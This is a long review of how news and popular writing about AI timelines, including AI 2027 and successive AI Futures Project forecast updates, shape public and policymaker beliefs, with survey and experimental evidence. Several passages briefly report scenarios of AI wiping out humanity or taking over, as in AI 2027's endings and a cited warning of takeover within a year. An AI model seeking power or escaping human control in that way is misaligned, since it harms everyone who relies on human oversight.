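# How popular media narratives about AI timelines shape public and policymaker beliefs

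## What is an AI timeline, and how can a media story change beliefs about it?

An AI timeline is a belief or forecast about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Others concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Researchers and company executives publish such forecasts, and journalists turn them into stories for the public. Whether those stories change what people believe is a separate question from whether changed beliefs alter what governments do. Communication researchers have spent more than half a century learning to distinguish such effects, mostly by studying subjects other than AI.

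### Forecasts and headline dates

A checkable timeline needs a milestone, a date and a probability. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Median" means that Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that point by mid-2028, and the same chance of reaching it later or never.

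A median summarizes a spread of probabilities over many years. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 16 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 48 percent thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 percent. A headline reading "AGI in 2027" would report the mode correctly but still mislead readers, because the forecaster sees an 84 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

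Something close to this happened to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose *AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might develop. In November 2025 they added a note to its web page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's pace had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. After news articles covered the group's later revisions, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected the record again in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explaining that their estimates had shifted gradually, not dramatically. To reduce confusion, they also switched the default settings of their public forecasting model from Lifland's numbers to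 Kokotajlo's.

Headlines can omit the probability. On November 19, 2026, the defense news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline saying that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase gives the early end of a forecast without its probability, so it would fit a 2 percent chance as well as the invented forecaster's 16 percent.

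A timeline can also leave its milestone undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post about whether such predictions can be graded, points out that the last of nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* reads "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee compares it with the median forecast of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The 23-year gap surely reflects both disagreement about the future and different meanings of "AGI", but without Benaich's definition nobody can tell how much comes from each.

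### Four things a story might change

A story about AI timelines could affect four outcomes. Attention is how much people notice and discuss the issue, including how prominent it is in their minds (salience). Belief here means when people expect advanced AI to arrive or how dangerous they expect it to be. Policy preference is what they want done about it. Government action is what officials do, such as holding hearings, giving speeches, passing laws or calling summits.

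A change in one of these does not necessarily change the next, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose every newspaper in a small country leads on the same day with a famous scientist's warning that AI will outperform people at most jobs by 2029. Web searches about AI triple that week, and the share of adults who name AI as one of the country's main problems rises from 5 to 15 percent. Pollsters also ask when AI will outperform people at most jobs, and the median answer is 2040, the same as a month earlier. Support for licensing powerful AI systems stays at 60 percent, and parliament does not change its calendar.

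Readers may have found the warning interesting without believing it. Those who favor licensing may have favored it all along because of scams and fake videos, which have nothing to do with the year 2029. The members of parliament may be busy with the budget. A researcher would therefore report a large media effect if they counted only searches, but none if they asked only about licensing.

### How a story could work on its readers

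Four ideas from communication research and political science describe how media might move these outcomes.

Agenda-setting concerns which issues people pay attention to. In its founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet committed to a candidate in the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the space and airtime that nine news sources gave each issue. The correlation between media emphasis and voters' priorities was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also checked whether voters were simply absorbing news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their preferred party.

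That correlation compares voters as a group with the media as a group, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that it did not prove their hypothesis. Editors might follow their readers' concerns, or events might drive both the coverage and the concerns. Agenda-setting predicts that a month of front pages about superintelligence would lead more people to name AI as an important issue. It does not predict whether they would expect superintelligence any sooner.

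Framing is how a story presents an issue once it has people's attention. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who or what caused it, how to judge it, and what to do. Entman illustrates this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. The certain program was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, and by 22 percent when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths.

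A 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030 is also a 70 percent chance of no AGI by then, and the two wordings may leave different impressions. Most news frames, however, change which facts readers see as well as the wording. A story about an AI race with China encourages readers to think about subsidies, while one about losing control of AI encourages them to think about limits, even if both give the same date. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, which content analysts sometimes forget. The distinction between framing and agenda-setting has also blurred over time. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount that agenda-setting researchers moved on from studying which issues the media cover to studying which attributes of an issue they stress.

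Cultivation works over years. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the theory in 1976, and they and their colleagues refined it in *Violence Profile No. 11* (1980). They had tracked violence in American television drama since 1967 and compared the beliefs of heavy and light viewers. Heavy viewers' outlooks tended to converge, a pattern they called mainstreaming. For example, non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents overall, but heavy viewing was associated with less mistrust among non-white respondents and more among white respondents. The association between viewing and beliefs was stronger where television matched people's own surroundings, as in high-crime neighborhoods, which they called resonance. For AI, the theory would predict that decades of films in which a machine wakes up and turns on its makers lead people to expect AI to arrive suddenly, though no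 single film would have a visible effect.

The measured associations are small. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 66 samples and found an overall effect of 0.123 between social media use and various attitudes and beliefs. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in this field, social media use accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation between people. The association was stronger for exposure to specific types of content than for general social media use, so time spent online may be a poor measure of exposure to AI stories.

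The fourth idea is that people borrow opinions from leaders they trust. Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), argued that people rarely carry fixed attitudes on specific issues. When asked, they put together an answer from whatever considerations are most prominent in their minds. Politically engaged people receive more messages than others do. In Zaller's RAS model (receive, accept, sample), people resist a message that conflicts with their leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. So if a party leader announced that AGI was three years away, attentive supporters might repeat the date, attentive opponents might dismiss it, and people who pay little attention to politics might never hear of it.

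Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the core of his model but retracted much of what surrounded it. He acknowledged that leaders often follow what they suspect voters already want, which weakens the case that their cues cause opinions. He also accepted evidence that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, a reply by political scientists at Stony Brook University and Williams College, goes further, arguing that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts and that people can sometimes judge information without a leader's cue. So when a poll answer about AI timelines matches a politician's view, the politician may not have caused it, and the respondent may not act on it.

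### What different kinds of evidence can show

The simplest evidence is a survey that asks people once about their media habits and their beliefs. Such a survey can show whether heavy readers of AI news expect AGI sooner, but not why. The news may have persuaded them, or they may seek it out because they already expected AGI soon. A software engineer may both read AI news and expect AGI soon because of their work. Adjusting for factors such as age and education helps only with the differences that the survey measured.

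Repeated polls ask new samples the same question over months or years to show whether opinion has changed. They work only if the wording stays the same, and a trend alone does not identify its cause. Panel surveys, which re-interview the same people, can also show whether a stable overall result means that nobody changed their mind or that equal numbers changed in opposite directions.

Before-and-after studies compare opinion in the days just before and after an event, such as a public warning or the release of a new AI model. They are most convincing when the event was a surprise and little else happened that week. Sampling error makes small effects hard to detect. If two polls each survey 1,000 people and opinion is near an even split, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to about 4.4 percentage points, so a story that moved opinion by two points would usually go undetected.

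In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers beyond sampling error is an effect of the text. The setting is less realistic than ordinary news reading, because participants read something they might have skipped at home, see no competing story, and typically answer within minutes. Such an experiment therefore shows that a text can change answers, but not that the news does so in everyday life. None of these designs measures government action. Researchers need records of hearings, bills and speeches for that.

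### Randomizing the news itself

The best evidence would come from randomizing real journalism, and King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, after years of negotiation with editors. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, they picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate (AI was not among them), and a group of two to five outlets agreed on a subject and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and quiet, and flipped a coin to decide in which week the outlets would publish these articles. In the other week, the outlets behaved as usual. The coin flip makes the design strong because a surprise event was equally likely to fall in either week.

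King and colleagues ran this procedure 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Publication raised the number of Twitter posts across the whole policy area, not just on the articles' narrow subject, by 19.4 percent on the first day. The effect had faded to about nothing by the sixth day. Over the week, an average of only three extra articles produced 13,166 extra posts. King and colleagues report this as a 62.7 percent increase, but they compare the week's extra posts with a single day's volume. Compared with the whole week's volume, the increase is 10.4 percent. The number of individual people posting also rose by 23.9 percent on the first day.

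The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Because each experiment was costly, King and colleagues added new ones only until the results were statistically significant, and they say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to about twice the estimate. The outlets, which included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and *Truthout*, also leaned left, and Twitter users don't represent the general public.

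The main result concerns attention. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' side, but King and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed may simply have spoken up.

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on both beliefs and preferences. The researchers worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, and showed volunteers a copy of its homepage containing either a true news item or a false one, which they corrected afterwards. Of those who saw a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5 percent answered that it had, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw a false report that it had risen. One short item thus produced a 33-point gap in factual belief. Effects on political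 attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero, and the same pattern held for news about unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap.

Some of that contrast may come from the questions. The preference item in the crime experiment was about facial recognition in public places, and a reader could learn that crime was falling without seeing any bearing on cameras. Volunteers also saw the item once and answered straight away. An AI timeline also differs from a crime statistic. The police have already counted last year's crimes, but there is no official figure for when AGI will arrive. A reader who sees "AGI by 2027" can also remember earlier predictions that failed, or suspect the forecaster of selling something. The 33-point shift therefore probably overstates how much one story could change beliefs about AGI's arrival.

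## What do news coverage and popular writing say about when advanced AI will arrive?

In the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, leading American newspapers published almost nothing about when AGI might arrive. Researchers who have examined AI news article by article mostly describe coverage of products, companies and present-day problems. The years people now debate, such as 2027, come largely from a few long texts by people who work in or near AI companies. Journalists summarize these texts, and many readers see only the summaries.

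### What researchers find when they code the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) is a content analysis, in which researchers record the same features of each article in a defined set. It covers eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets, which Brennen listed in a talk as the Telegraph, the Guardian, the BBC, HuffPost, the British edition of Wired, and Mail Online and the Daily Mail, counted as one. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles centered on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice the share from universities.

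*What to expect when you're expecting robots*, by the same team, examines the expectations the articles encouraged. It argues that reporters' choice of sources and comparisons built up a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could supposedly solve almost anything. For example, one article might describe a program that reads X-rays, and another a program that screens job applicants. Each program does one thing, but both articles call it "AI", so a regular reader could come away with the idea of a single technology that can do everything. That reader might think AGI was close, or already here, without having seen a forecast.

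In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found more caution in the American press. They collected 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, and their agreement scores were generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

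Benefits dominated 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks 37 percent, but few articles made grand promises. Complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than hype. Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Only five articles dealt solely with the future, and only five mentioned fears of mass job losses. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and usually when someone was criticizing them as unrealistic.

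These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things and covered different periods. Brennen and colleagues mainly measured who prompted stories and who spoke in them, while Vicsek and colleagues mainly measured tone. Industry voices were also prominent in the American sample, where 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company. In the three American newspapers, AI coverage peaked in 2019, declined, and surged only in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues therefore studied a year of disillusionment, when reporters were writing about the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson.

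Tone varied with the sources cited. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of articles that cited no such people. This doesn't prove that quoting a vendor makes an article optimistic, because reporters covering a successful product launch have both good news and a vendor to quote. Costs still dominated in about a fifth of the vendor-only articles, because reporters added their own criticism.

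Newspapers seem to have stayed fairly critical after ChatGPT appeared. *Less hype, more drama*, a study by researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen, examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. It found some fascination with ChatGPT, but also more nuance and criticism than people had assumed.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated the moral of each story and reduced it to keywords. North American stories tended toward words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", while stories from the other regions more often stressed development and cooperation.

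To see whether this caution was specific to AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles from the same search that were not really about AI. In North America, an AI article had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 41 percent for a comparison article and 13 to 15 percent for AI articles in the other regions. North American coverage of AI was therefore more negative than AI coverage elsewhere, but less negative than North American coverage of other subjects.

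North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and adjusting for overall tone cut that gap to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. The adjustment may exaggerate this, since a warning about AI is itself negative and adjusting for tone removes some of it. The two models also agreed only weakly to moderately on which keywords were most common.

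Piper and Pearman's newest articles date from seven months before *AI 2027* came out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still relatively scarce, partly because the subject became prominent so recently. The existing studies deal mostly with tone, sources and themes, so repeating them on 2026 news would not necessarily show how often journalists give a date for AGI or whether they include a probability. Individual forecasts offer better evidence because one can compare what the forecaster wrote with what newspapers printed.

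### The texts behind the dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible and superintelligence could follow by the end of the decade. The work was widely read in policy circles, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

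*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, reached a much wider audience. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents are unreliable assistants in mid-2025 and go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which a few people gain power that nobody can take back. The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the authors, rewrote the text to make it engaging.

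The 2026 post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says millions of people have read the AI 2027 scenario, including US Vice President Vance. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten, refers to the scenario's "worldwide fame". Both sources are friendly to the scenario and neither gives a count of readers, but national newspapers in Britain and the United States certainly covered it.

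*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the most alarming title of these texts but gives no date for superintelligence. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the timing much harder to predict than the outcome, and a reader could accept their whole argument while not expecting superintelligence until 2060.

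In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Anyone who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

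### How *AI 2027* became a date

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, and it had never been Lifland's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both men's forecasts over several years. They define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at almost any kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
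|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft of *AI 2027*) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander said openly that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that his co-authors' medians were later. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they saw roughly a four in five chance of things going more slowly. But this caveat was in a blog post, and Kokotajlo was less careful in an interview. The Star quoted him as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". It is therefore understandable that some reporters took 2027 to be the group's firm prediction.

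In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that the authors' timelines had become a bit longer. After the group released a new forecasting model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian report, reported that Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put superintelligence closer to 2034. It also described 2027 as the authors' central estimate when the scenario was published, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were already later than that.

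Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI slipped by about two and a half years, though comparing 2027 with 2034 would suggest seven. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all made the same two mistakes. They compared an old mode with a new median, and they attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo when the default settings were Lifland's. Comparing 2027 with 2034 can also mix up milestones, since AGI and superintelligence may arrive years apart.

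In 2026 the forecasts moved in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. They said their biggest error was predicting that AI would become more prominent in people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure.

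In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives a simple way to calculate when AI will fully automate coding, which shows how much a date can depend on a few estimates. The calculation starts from "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over normal speed. He estimated that this gain was doubling every five months and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

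Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that the doubling time is closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. If uplift in August 2026 was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the five-month doubling time would put the date in spring 2030. The group clarified that its forecasts assume AI will develop as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowing AI down would not prove them wrong. News reports can easily leave out this assumption.

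A much larger revision followed on November 10, 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. All the authors now thought AI would probably become able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed its progress. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

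Others also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report, including a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on the many skeptics.

Coverage soon left out the probabilities again. The Defense One headline about superintelligence "as soon as next year" appeared nine days after the group's update. On November 27, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, by writing that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year" (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo's own estimate may well have been at the top of the 35 to 65 percent range, but that range was for a lesser milestone, and even 65 percent leaves a 35 percent chance of not reaching it in time.

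Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, which makes him and Kokotajlo sound 13 years apart. Patel also asked them how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50 percent, and they agreed that the difference was not huge.

### Do short timelines serve the companies?

People commonly explain early dates by saying that they are good for business. A company has a more attractive pitch to investors if it says AGI is two years away rather than thirty. Vicsek and colleagues draw on the sociology of expectations, which studies how promises about a technology attract the money and political support it needs. Vicsek also says in the Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026) that people who make predictions about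 AI often have a direct stake in its success.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gives the company some credit for making a prediction but considers it too imprecise and unlikely to come true.

The usual reply to the claim that AI warnings are meant to attract investment is that some of the loudest come from people who took a financial risk to make them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he declined to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, a decision that at the time put his shares in it at risk. He and his coauthors now call for the whole industry to pause or slow down, which would hurt the companies' revenue. They also published longer timelines in 2025, which would be unlikely to attract investment.

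This is decent evidence that Kokotajlo is sincere, but sincere people can still influence one another. Lifland recalls in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that in 2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had corrected for this influence, assuming that people drawn to AI and AI safety lean toward early dates.

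Forecasters' track records are a better guide to their reliability than their motives. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, which is consistent with a commercial motive to exaggerate. But AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated it by even more. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

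Todd has a stake in the result, because critics accused him of falling for CEO hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. Optimistic forecasts look better after a period of rapid progress, and 18 months of near-term forecasts are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Still, his results suggest that people should treat executives' dates as somewhat early rather than dismiss them.

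### Do journalists neglect AGI?

Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, thinks reporters have been too quick to dismiss AGI as marketing. In his prediction for 2025, *The media reckons with AGI*, he complains that most journalists respond to the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff", although people at AI companies genuinely expect to build it. He compares this with coverage of climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988, but newsrooms gave both sides equal time for decades, and Hashim thinks the public and policymakers took the problem less seriously as a result. He wants more reporters covering AI and more stories about how AGI would affect policing, war and inequality.

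The near absence of AGI from American newspapers in 2021 and 2022 supports Hashim's complaint. Other critics think the press pays too much attention to distant dangers. Nielsen cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that stories about extinction distract people from discrimination and environmental damage. Both complaints can be fair, because a newspaper can run a picture of the Terminator without examining whether AGI by 2027 is plausible.

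The climate comparison is limited because Hansen was describing warming that scientists had already measured, whereas nobody has built AGI and informed people disagree by a decade or more about when somebody will. Hashim wrote that many people at AI companies expected it within two years. Those two years are nearly over, and Kokotajlo and Erdil are still debating when it will come. Hashim acknowledged that such people could be wrong, as others had been before them. He also had a professional interest in the remedy, as grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI reporting. But his case doesn't depend on any particular year. If there is even a modest chance of AGI soon, newspapers have good reason to examine the forecasts closely, including who made them and how likely the forecasters think they are to come true.

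## Where do people who are not experts get their beliefs about AI?

In surveys, Americans say they hear about AI mainly through social media and the news, and about half say they have used a chatbot for work or study. A few mention the *Terminator* films when asked what AI brings to mind. Researchers have linked some of these sources to people's attitudes, mostly whether they like AI, fear it or want more of it. Fewer have studied whether a source affects when people expect AGI.

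*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that question. It applies cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to media shifts people's picture of the world, to AGI. Its subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment. Cultivation researchers have long separated people's estimates of facts from their general outlook, and for AI, one may not predict the other. Someone might dread AGI without expecting it before 2080, or expect it by 2030 and feel calm about it. Asking people only how worried they are would therefore reveal little about their timelines.

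### Interviewing the same people twice

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a 2020 panel survey to test whether following the news came before a change in attitude. The survey organization NORC interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. In March, respondents reported how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction, and talked to family, friends or co-workers about new technology. Both times, they said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

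They then used each person's March score, media habits and background to predict their score in the fall. Among otherwise similar people with the same March score, those who followed technology news nearly every day ended up a modest 0.3 points or so more favorable than those who rarely did. For comparison, women ended up 0.22 points less favorable than men with the same March score. Science fiction and conversation made no significant difference on their own. Magazines, documentaries, podcasts and social media didn't predict support for AI either.

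Brewer and colleagues attribute the result to the tone of the news. Of the 114 stories about AI they examined from the months of the survey, 55 percent presented it as a tool of progress and 33 percent as a "Pandora's box", a danger that could get out of control. If readers tend to adopt whichever view they encounter more often, frequent readers will become more favorable toward AI. The same process would make them less favorable if coverage turned negative, so we can't infer from a 2020 result how technology news affects its readers now.

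Some habits seemed to matter in combination. Among science fiction fans, the model predicted less favorable views for those who regularly talked about technology (a score of 1.77) than for those who never did (2.65). The researchers suggest that menacing films may give people more to talk about than friendly ones. But among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more favorable than people who never watched the genre (2.89 compared with 2.30). These gaps look large because they compare people at the extremes of two habits. All the combinations the researchers tested added less than one percentage point to the variation that the model explained.

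### Why the second interview helps

Technology news may make people favorable to AI, or it may attract people who already are, and a single survey could not have shown which. Brewer and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people who had the same score in March, which no other study discussed here can do.

The adjustment is imperfect. A person who scored one point higher than somebody else in March scored only about half a point higher in the fall, probably in part because three survey questions are a rough measure of what someone thinks. For example, a gadget lover who reads technology news every day might give a few lukewarm answers in March because of a bad mood, then return to their usual answers by September. They would appear in the analysis as a news reader who warmed to AI, even though their opinion never changed.

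Self-reported media habits are also inaccurate, because hardly anyone counts the technology stories they read in a month. Random errors will hide real associations, but if enthusiasts remember AI stories that bored readers forget, the errors will create an association that doesn't exist. The survey also asked about technology news in general, so someone who read many stories about phones and none about AI would count as a heavy reader.

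The biggest limitation for the subject of timelines is that all three questions were about the AI policies people want, which don't reveal when they expect AGI to arrive. Someone could support AI research because they think AGI is close, or because they think it is so far away that the research is harmless.

### How much do the films matter?

In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers", and 11 percent mentioned science fiction. The most common science fiction answers were *Terminator* and Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in those films, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named either. Another 15 mentioned *I, Robot*, and 10 mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* or its murderous computer, HAL.

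Respondents' descriptions of AI were more negative than those in the news. Thirteen percent gave a Pandora's box answer and 9 percent gave one about progress, whereas progress was the more common theme in the news. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to give a Pandora's box answer, while people who followed technology news were more likely to give both kinds of answer.

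People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it. The paper reports an odds ratio of 10.02, but its coefficient of 0.28 implies a ratio of about 1.3 for each step up in viewing. The films seem to supply some of the examples people use, which is a weaker influence than shaping their opinions.

The same films came up five years later. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 to describe the risks and benefits of AI in their own words. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that a "notable share" mentioned *Terminator* or *2001*. She said such films had primed people to think of AI as sinister decades before chatbots existed.

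Most people gave reasons for worrying other than loss of control, the theme of both films. Of the 57 percent who rated the risks to society as high, 27 percent wrote about AI eroding human abilities and relationships, and 18 percent about inaccurate information. Loss of control came third, at 17 percent. One schoolteacher wrote about children losing the struggle of real learning, which was probably not a worry about losing control of AI.

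Yam admitted never having seen *2001* but knew it was about a supercomputer gone wrong. This points to a weakness in studies that compare heavy viewers with light ones. If nearly everyone knows the story of *Terminator*, including people who have never watched it, the films could have influenced the whole population without creating much difference between the two groups.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 US residents in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI. Respondents could give several answers. About 47 percent named news, 46 percent entertainment and 39 percent social sources. People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, but so were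 people who got their information from the news.

How realistic people found the films mattered more than whether they used them as a source. The table compares people who agreed that entertainment media depict AI realistically with those who disagreed. The percentages come from the paper's counts. Those for relationships and optimism leave out people who took neither side.

| Belief | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is not realistic |
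|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

In Nader and colleagues' study, people who found the depictions of AI realistic were just under three times as likely to imagine a relationship with an AI. Nader and colleagues report the figure as nearly four times, but that is the ratio of the odds, not of the percentages. They also report a statistically significant difference between the groups on AI taking over the world, but chance could easily produce a gap of five points between groups of this size.

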